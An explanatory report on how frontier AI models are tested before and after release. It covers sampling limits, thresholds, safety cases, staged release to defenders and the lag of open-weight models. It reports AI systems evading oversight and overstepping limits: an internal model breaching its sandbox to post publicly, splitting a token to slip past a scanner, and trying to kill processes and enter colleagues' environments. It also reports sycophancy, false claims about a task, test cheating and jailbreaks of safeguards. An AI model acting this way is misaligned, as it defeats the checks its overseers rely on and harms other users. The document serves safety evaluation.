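One remedy is to use real conversations. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes information that identifies the user, deletes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An automated system then labels the new reply. OpenAI used this method to estimate that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies, or 1 in 1,800, might break its harassment policy before other safeguards acted.

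A new model that continues a real person's conversation with an older model has less reason to suspect a test. But because the older model wrote the earlier replies, the test doesn't show whether the new one would lead a conversation astray over many turns. OpenAI also warns that estimates from this method are sometimes significantly biased.

Testers can also check their methods on models with known faults. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, and an experiment in which auditors tried to catch models trained to sabotage the company. If auditors miss an implanted fault, they have little reason to trust the same methods when they find nothing in a new model. Success is harder to interpret, because the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment was overt and auditors might miss subtler sabotage.

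AISI points out that a very capable model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success, and that the institute's current methods might not detect this behaviour. Even a perfectly realistic test would then find no sabotage if the model saw a high risk of being caught.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in use can have faults that testers never see. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, the chance that it never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers need

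(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a behaviour occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If people then use the model ten million times a day, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times a day.

Few behaviour tests are that large. OpenAI's 100 runs of each scheming scenario gave about a 1% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, and all 1,300 runs together gave about a 12% chance. Those tests were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so it should be more common in them than in ordinary use, but nobody knows by how much.

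Cost is part of the reason. At five cents per short conversation, 30,000 runs cost $1,500. The same number of runs would cost $1.5 million if each required the model to work for hours with software tools, at $50 a run.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a fault appears every time in one situation out of 10,000 and never in the others. Testers who run 100 randomly chosen situations 300 times each do 30,000 runs but have only a 1% chance of finding the fault. Testing a new situation is far more likely to reveal this kind of fault than repeating an old one.

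Evaluation awareness further increases the number of runs needed. If a model recognises 52% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 48% of runs provide useful evidence, so testers need about 62,400 runs. If it recognises every test, no number of runs is enough.

Testers can find faults faster with a targeted search than by sampling at random, but a targeted search doesn't measure how often those faults will occur in normal use. Anthropic has developed a method that looks for whole categories of requests that reliably make a model act out of character. It has also tried to forecast rare failures from small sets of test data. Such forecasts assume that untested cases follow a pattern visible in the tested ones.

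### What a clean result is worth

A test that finds no fault is the strongest evidence when the fault would show up often if the model had it, and the model has no reason to hide it. If a model honestly points out the errors in 3,000 varied and realistic business plans, its developer can be fairly confident that it won't flatter most customers. A few customers may still get bad advice, but the developer can correct the model when they complain.

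How much a test of safeguards shows depends on who attacks them. Anthropic reports that experts attacked a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the American and British institutes found universal jailbreaks in versions of the system that they attacked. The 3,000 hours were good evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but later testers were right to keep trying.

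Clean test results are weakest as evidence that a capable model won't commit rare, deliberate sabotage. A developer shouldn't give an agent control of its training systems or security records just because the agent passed a behaviour test. The developer should limit what the agent can do and monitor it closely enough to prevent serious harm even if the test missed something.

Bad results can be interpreted with less caution, and they give the developer something specific to investigate, such as GPT-5.5's false claims about the impossible programming task. If a retest after a repair doesn't find the fault, that is useful evidence that this particular fault is gone, as long as the testers received the repaired version.

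## Deciding on release and checking again afterwards

Test results alone rarely determine whether a developer should release a model. Someone has to judge whether a hacking score is too high, whether the safeguards make up for it, and whether a fault found in the last week justifies delaying the launch. Outsiders can check that judgement more easily if the developer has settled in advance which results would stop a release and who decides.

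### Thresholds and decision-makers

A threshold ties a test result to an action before anyone knows the result. Without one, a team that wants to launch can look at a worrying score and find reasons to accept it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of oversight.

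OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

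In August 2026, OpenAI saw early signs that a model called Astra might reach Critical for hacking, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Partly for that reason, it stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Crossing OpenAI's highest threshold led to stronger safeguards and a delay, but the company has since released models under the Astra name.

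Thresholds also go out of date. OpenAI wrote most of the original framework in December 2023 and now considers it obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Revising it is sensible, but a developer that can rewrite its thresholds can also raise one that a finished model is about to cross. The developer can guard against this by publishing each change with its date and reasons, and applying it only to models it hasn't tested yet.

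There is some evidence that OpenAI's board committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had often asked for more information before a final review. A smaller company has no such committee, but it can name one person who has the authority to stop a release and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

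### The written safety argument

A safety case is a written argument that a particular use of a model is safe enough, with the evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes such documents as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and notes that other safety-critical industries use them. For a closed model with strong hacking skills, the outline might look like this:

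- **Claim:** Releasing the model won't make serious attacks by inexperienced criminals noticeably more common.
- **Argument:** The model could help such people, but its filters block most of their requests, and account reviews catch most of those who get past the filters.
- **Evidence:** Outside experts attacked the release version for two weeks, and reviewers identified most of the test accounts that behaved like criminals.
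- **Assumptions:** Nobody steals the model, the filters stay switched on, and customers can't train the model further.
- **Expiry:** The argument lapses if an assumption fails or someone publishes a method that gets past the filters.

Writing the argument down reveals steps that a list of test scores would leave out. Suppose the filters miss 10% of serious attempts and the account reviews miss 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attempts get past both (0.10 × 0.05). But if the filters also miss every attempt that the reviews miss, 5% get past both. Testing each protection separately can't show which is true, so the safety case needs a test of both together.

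OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. It still thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

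The developer writes the case for its own model, which is the main weakness of the method. An outside reviewer can help by writing the opposing case. If the reviewer can describe a plausible route to serious harm that the developer's case doesn't address, the developer has more work to do before release.

### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

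| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, company messages, source code and internal systems | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect to it | The model's own training, filters and investigations of suspicious accounts |

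What a model can damage inside the company changes most when it moves from research to staff use. Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replays records of real programming sessions to see what the model would do. It also tests how easily a monitor can spot misbehaviour, since a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat.

Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes a system card and looks again at the alerts from staff use. Outsiders test its most capable models at this stage. The rules would be stronger if they also included a short outside test before staff use.

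A review is of little use if nobody can carry out a decision to stop. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

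### Release, stage, repair or withhold

A decision-maker usually has four options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | The evidence supports the safety case, and the developer can correct remaining faults | Rare faults reach many people quickly |
| Release in stages | The model is useful to defenders but dangerous to others, or needs observation in real use | Somebody has to choose who gets it first |
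| Repair and retest | Testers found a specific fault that the developer can fix | The repair may fail or cause a new fault |
| Withhold | The developer can't reduce a severe risk, or can't measure it | Users lose the benefits, and a competitor may release something similar |

A repaired safeguard needs to be tested again. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could confirm that the last repair to the model's hacking safeguards worked. Restricting the model to a few customers until the institute had checked the repair would have been a reasonable compromise.

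Anthropic took the fourth option for a whole class of models in November 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the pause will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. The pause doesn't remove existing models, and Anthropic could still give a new model to selected users.

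Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. This delay is separate from the release pause, which can hold back a finished model, although some headlines merged the two decisions. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

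Amodei said the company may extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outsiders can't predict or check a decision that depends on the company's own satisfaction. The promise would be easier to judge if the company published a test, such as requiring that outside experts fail to break the new filters for a set number of days.

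Amodei also wants developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Testers could use that time, though 14 days is shorter than the 20 business days that are appropriate for most outside tests under the EU Code.

### Claude Mythos Preview and release to defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other models to soon have similar abilities, possibly in the hands of people less committed to using them safely. It therefore wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first, and called this effort Project Glasswing.

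The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). More than 40 other organisations got access. Willison (2026), an independent programmer with no role in the project, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

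The partners used the model to search their own software. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or over 200 a day, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic reported that progress was now limited by how fast people could check, report and repair flaws, rather than by how fast flaws could be found.

If an engineer needs three working days to check a flaw, agree on a repair and test it, 10,000 flaws would take one engineer 30,000 working days, or about 136 years. A developer planning a staged release should therefore measure defenders' head start by how many flaws have been repaired. A list of flaws that are still open when the model becomes public does little for defenders, and it would help attackers if stolen.

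On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements first, a sensible condition after the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April.

#### Who gets the head start

Early access favours companies that are already large. A security firm with Mythos Preview could find flaws that a smaller competitor would miss, and advertise the result to the competitor's customers. Several launch partners also develop AI models or sell the computing power that runs them. Smaller companies may struggle to meet the security requirements, so widening the project doesn't fully remove the advantage.

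Still, there are good reasons to start with large companies. A fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the fix, including people who never had access to the model. Including the Linux Foundation also brought in free software that companies of every size use. The case is weaker for security firms, because what they learn may improve products that protect only their paying customers.

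A developer can reduce the unfairness by publishing the criteria for access, reserving places for small organisations and maintainers of free software, and setting a date for reviewing the restriction. It could also require participants to report flaws to the software's maintainers before using the findings in a product. These measures would cost the developer little compared with running the model.

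OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for giving defenders priority. It describes a "defender's window", a short period when defenders can benefit from AI before strong hacking abilities become widely available. OpenAI runs programmes that give vetted specialists in cyber defence and life sciences more capable models than the public gets. The argument depends on the window being short, so it supports a head start of weeks or months but not permanent priority.

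### When the US government stepped in

Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with a public model, Fable 5, in June. The law firm HSF Kramer describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use. Anthropic had given the government a preview and worked with it to reduce the risks. But within days of the release, there were reports that people could bypass the safeguards and use the model for hacking.

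On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to separate US citizens from other users, so it switched the models off worldwide. On 26 June, the government let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

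According to HSF Kramer, the United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The shutdown affected companies that had played no part in the dispute. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over losing access.

The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. OpenAI initially limited the model to a smaller group of approved organisations while officials examined security concerns. This resembled Anthropic's release to defenders in April, except that the government had asked for the restriction.

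#### Voluntary review or licensing

The administration says its review of new models is voluntary. Its executive order of 2 June states that it creates no compulsory licence or permit, and officials present the review as a balance between American leadership in AI and the security of important computer systems. The review is formally voluntary, since a developer can release a model without asking permission, and OpenAI received a request about GPT-5.6, not an order.

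HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out. Lawfare went further in October, calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The argument is strong because a developer that has seen a competitor lose a product in 90 minutes will hesitate to refuse a request, even if the order's text gives it a choice.

In some ways the arrangement is harder on developers than ordinary licensing. A licensing law would normally specify what evidence developers must provide, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. The rules for this arrangement are unpublished, and Anthropic lost access to its market even though it had cooperated. But the government has imposed such controls on only one developer's models, and it withdrew them in less than three weeks. If it used them whenever a developer refused a review, the arrangement would differ little in practice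 from licensing.

Developers can prepare for another intervention by building, before launch, the means to restrict access by country, customer or ability, so that a problem with one group of users doesn't force them to disconnect everyone. They can also ask government testers to state in writing which concerns remain open at release. Businesses that depend on a frontier model should know which other model they would switch to.

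### Decisions that failed despite testing

#### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

In its account of the episode the following week, OpenAI said that the update had done well on its standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

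The user trial was weak evidence because people tend to like flattery, so a more flattering version could win because of that fault. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which probably contributed to the problem. The training and the trial therefore shared a bias that only the expert testers were in a position to notice.

OpenAI later promised to treat such doubts as a possible reason to block a launch, even when the measurements look good. A company could put that promise into practice by letting any tester file a written objection that the decision-maker must answer before release. In this case, OpenAI could reasonably have answered by spending a few days comparing how the old and new versions responded to bad ideas.

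#### The long-running internal model

In 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model then did things that its existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post results only to the company's messaging system, but the contest's rules called for a submission on the software site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

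In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token to fetch other systems' private solutions. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never received the whole token. The model wrote explicitly that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step could look harmless by itself, so a monitor that checked one action at a time could miss the purpose of the sequence.

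OpenAI stopped staff access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the earlier ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

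An outside reviewer might have rated two of the "low-severity" cases as more serious, since both attempts failed without the model choosing to stop. In one, the model ran a command to end every process it had permission to stop in one computing environment, which failed only because it timed out. In the other, the model tried and failed to enter computing environments that belonged to other employees.

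OpenAI restored limited access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. On the same day, its investigators linked the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's own agents. The report concerned staff use of one model, so the two findings don't conflict, but a good record in one part of a company is weak evidence about the others.

Both the flattering update and the long-running model got through the tests OpenAI had at the time. The long-running model's failure did far less harm because only a limited group had the model and OpenAI was watching what it did. Even so, the company couldn't fully reverse the leak. It quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their entries.

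### What to publish and what to hold back

A developer that publishes everything may help attackers, but one that publishes only a favourable summary gives customers nothing they can check. The best choice depends on who can use the information and whether a repair exists:

| Information | Who should receive it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tested, testers, access and time | Everyone | At release |
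| Results, known limits and unresolved disagreements | Everyone, without details that would help an attacker | At release |
| A working method of getting past safeguards | The developer and the testers who will check the repair | Immediately, with a general description for the public later |
| A flaw in another organisation's software | Whoever maintains the software | Immediately, and the public once a repair is available |
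| Details useful for making a weapon | Specialists with the necessary clearance | Only when their work requires it |
| An attack on a real system | The victim and any authority that needs to act, then the public | The victim as soon as possible |

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model that customers couldn't buy. Publishing a card for a restricted model is a practice worth copying, because the model can affect people who have no access to it.

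Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of unreleased models had uncovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The announcement was still useful to the public because the companies said that newer American standards weren't affected and that they were speeding up their own switch to them.

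OpenAI's November rules let any employee propose making an incident public. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Staff can therefore raise embarrassing cases, but everyone involved in the decision works for OpenAI. Outside testers should keep the right to announce that an incident took place, even if they have to wait for a fix before explaining it.

### When to test again

A release decision applies to the system that testers examined, with its tools, safeguards and budget. The developer should list in advance the changes that would reopen it:

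- **New tools or permissions.** If a model gains access to email, passwords or a command line, testers should repeat the behaviour and hacking tests with that access.
- **New safeguards.** Besides attacking a repaired filter again, testers should check whether it now blocks legitimate work, because annoyed customers will press the developer to weaken it.
- **Further training.** Even a small update meant to change a model's tone can change its behaviour, as with GPT-4o.
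- **A larger budget.** The earlier result covers only the amount of work that testers allowed.
- **An incident or a new attack.** The developer should add the case to its tests and try variations on it, first on the affected model and then on others with similar training or safeguards.

Budgets are easy to overlook because the model doesn't change. Suppose testers allowed $100 of work per attempt and found no successful break-in. If the price of running the model falls by three quarters in a year, an attacker with $100 can buy four times as much work as the testers allowed. Time limits also restrict what a test can find. A test that stopped OpenAI's long-running model after 30 minutes would have missed the weakness that the model needed an hour to find.

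These triggers should also apply to models that only staff can use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, applies to released models and only in some cases to internal ones. OpenAI did not release the long-running model to the public during the period it describes, but the model still published material outside the company.

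Someone has to watch for the triggers, ideally the person who can also restrict access while the new tests run. Developers should keep the previous version ready and practise switching back to it. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because it ran the model on its own systems and still had the older version.

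## Testing less-capable models

Most AI models are far less capable than frontier models. Small companies train their own, adapt someone else's, or build a product on a model that was advanced a year ago. These models often need less testing for weapons and professional hacking capabilities, because attackers can already download better tools. They rarely need less testing for mistakes and manipulation in everyday use, and may need more.

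### The case for lighter testing

A new model does little extra harm if a better one is already free. If a free model solves half the tasks in a hacking test, for example, criminals gain little from a new one that solves a fifth. The January 2025 draft of NIST's guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, follows this reasoning. It recommends that developers consider what a model adds to the tools people already have, and keep their precautions in proportion to the risk.

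A model can also be further behind in a dangerous skill than its general scores suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 95 days behind the best public closed models when its weights were released. Its hacking results were much weaker. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw and asks it to build a complete working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on this test, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

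The other argument against outside testing of less-capable models is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the cheapest kind of audit costs $300,000 or more, which could equal several salaries at a ten-person company. Qualified testers are also scarce, and a team that spends a month testing a weak model isn't available to test a strong one.

### The case against

A weaker model may be the better choice for an attacker because it is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. This advantage disappears on harder targets. On AISI's simulated corporate network, V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4-Pro and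 wasn't the best hacking model even then.

Less-capable models often have weaker safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model refused none of the hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

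Some evidence suggests that criminals are using less-capable models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models. It considered the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind. This is better evidence that weak models increase the number of attacks than that they make new kinds possible.

#### Can small models find serious flaws?

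AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, argued in April 2026 that less-capable models can also find security flaws. It gave small open-weight models code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Claude Mythos Preview, and reported that they reproduced much of the analysis. Critics objected that AISLE had already done the hardest part by choosing the code. Pointing out a flaw in one page of code is much easier than finding that page in an operating system with millions of lines. A model that flags all code as flawed would also pass such a test, so testers need to include repaired code and count false alarms.

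A test by the research group Epoch AI is more convincing because the model had to produce working attacks. When programmers fix a flaw in Firefox, they publish the changed code before most users receive the update. Epoch AI gave such fixes to the open-weight model GLM-5.3 (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). The model identified what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks let an attacker copy files from a user's computer once the user visited a prepared website.

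The fixes showed the model where to look, as AISLE's selection had. Real attackers get this help too, since the fixes are public, but they would still have to lure people to the website.

#### A sceptic's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had comparable skills and had been available for more than a month without much visible damage. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

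The wave doesn't refute him, because defenders with closed models also find and disclose flaws. His original evidence was also weaker than it looked. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and Mythos Preview scores 165. A better test of his argument began on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. UK AISI found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges.

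The argument for lighter testing is therefore strongest for a model that is worse than a free alternative at every dangerous skill and no cheaper to run. A developer can check both conditions in a few days. The argument doesn't cover harm to people who use the model for ordinary work, because that harm doesn't depend on whether criminals have a better model.

### Does weakness explain cheating?

In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it.

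OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's less capable Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The design of the test and the other results make it doubtful that weak models cheat only because they can't do the work honestly.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each one's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If each scenario had only five runs, a cheating rate of 0.8% would mean one case in 125 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be above 4%. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, Gray Swan gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the models that cheat least is therefore uncertain, but chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

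| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Capability may explain part of the difference. Gemini 4 Argon scores 166 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 157 for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Flash. But the Gemini 4 models cheated at least ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan's best performer, even though an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, scores only three points above Argon. The four open-weight models also trail the frontier, yet all of them cheated less than Flash. In METR's tests earlier in the year, the powerful GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public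 model.

The developer seems to matter more, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Both companies may have trained their models harder against this behaviour. Testers could separate the two explanations by first finding out which scenarios each model can complete honestly, then comparing cheating only on those.

Gray Swan has conflicts of interest. It pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy, but sells private tests to developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety, and OpenAI's models took the top four places. Gray Swan publishes the results for each model and environment but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the whole test. A company choosing a model could run a few dozen tasks of its own to see whether the pattern holds.

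Models also rank differently depending on which fault is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting agent hijacking through hidden instructions. A company can't assume a model that does well on one of these tests will do well on the other.

### How frontier results warn about later models

When outside testers find a dangerous ability in a new closed model, they also get an early warning, because some developer will probably release an open-weight model with the same ability later. The time between the two releases is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

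Raschka measures the delay by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and looking up when a public closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The delay is longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on an index of several hacking tests. UK AISI used its own tasks and in July estimated a range that overlaps with the paper's.

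| Comparison | Leading open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| General ability, American models only (Raschka) | Ergo | 6 |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Lee and Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |

These figures are estimates, and some models' scores on the hacking index come from only a few tests. The delay also changes between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out, and the delay rose to 93 days simply because time passed. The next strong open-weight release will reduce it again, so defenders should plan for the shorter delay.

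UK AISI warned in July that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5, about five months after Anthropic released it in June, and the institute concluded that the gap had broadly held. This is only one confirmation, and it covers only hacking, so it doesn't show that the delay would be the same for biology.

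#### What defenders can do in that time

Suppose testers show in January that a new closed model can break into a common type of office network. A hospital group uses a similar model to search its own systems and finds 600 serious flaws. Its staff can repair four per working day.

- With six and a half months, or about 140 working days, they repair 560 flaws.
- With three months, or about 65 working days, they repair 260.
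- With 64 days, or about 45 working days, they repair 180.

Even the longest delay leaves 40 flaws unrepaired, so the order of repair matters. The staff should start with systems that can be reached from the internet or hold patient records, and disconnect old equipment they can't repair.

Testing before release gives defenders a longer head start. The delay that Raschka and the others measure begins when a closed model becomes public, so a warning two months before then gives defenders two more months. The tester has to be free to pass the warning on, which is another reason for the contract to set terms for publication and incident notice.

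The Firefox test shows that the head start doesn't help once a fix is public, because even a model well behind the frontier can use the fix to attack people who haven't installed the update. For that flaw, defenders have the days or weeks until the update arrives instead of six months. Software makers can help by publishing the changed code and the update together, and organisations can help by installing updates automatically.

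In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged organisations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer keep such AI abilities away from malicious users. Attackers' next step is to run the models on their own equipment, where no provider can see what they do. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer hardware have matched frontier performance within a year.

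Testers can use the delay between frontier and open-weight models to schedule tests. When they find a dangerous ability in a frontier model, they record the date and test the best open-weight models again after the expected delay, which is four months for hacking.

### Testing a model that anyone can change

Because users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, testers should do the same before release and examine what the model can do without them. The US framework exempts these models from its review, so the developer usually has to initiate the testing.

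OpenAI's retraining of its gpt-oss models in 2025 is the best-known example. For biology, OpenAI gave the models a web browser and trained them on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, it trained them to solve practice challenges in a programming environment. In both cases, it rewarded successful attempts.

The retrained models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" level in both fields. They were slightly better at biology than other open-weight models but didn't advance the state of the art much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

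A developer makes the first comparison to find out whether the model is dangerous at all, and the second to find out whether it gives attackers anything new. The developer needs both because, with only the second, each new release could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still look harmless.

OpenAI tested what its own staff could do in 2025, but attackers can keep trying for years with better training methods. No single study can remove this weakness, so a model's test results should be well below the dangerous level before anyone publishes its weights.

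#### Leaving out dangerous skills

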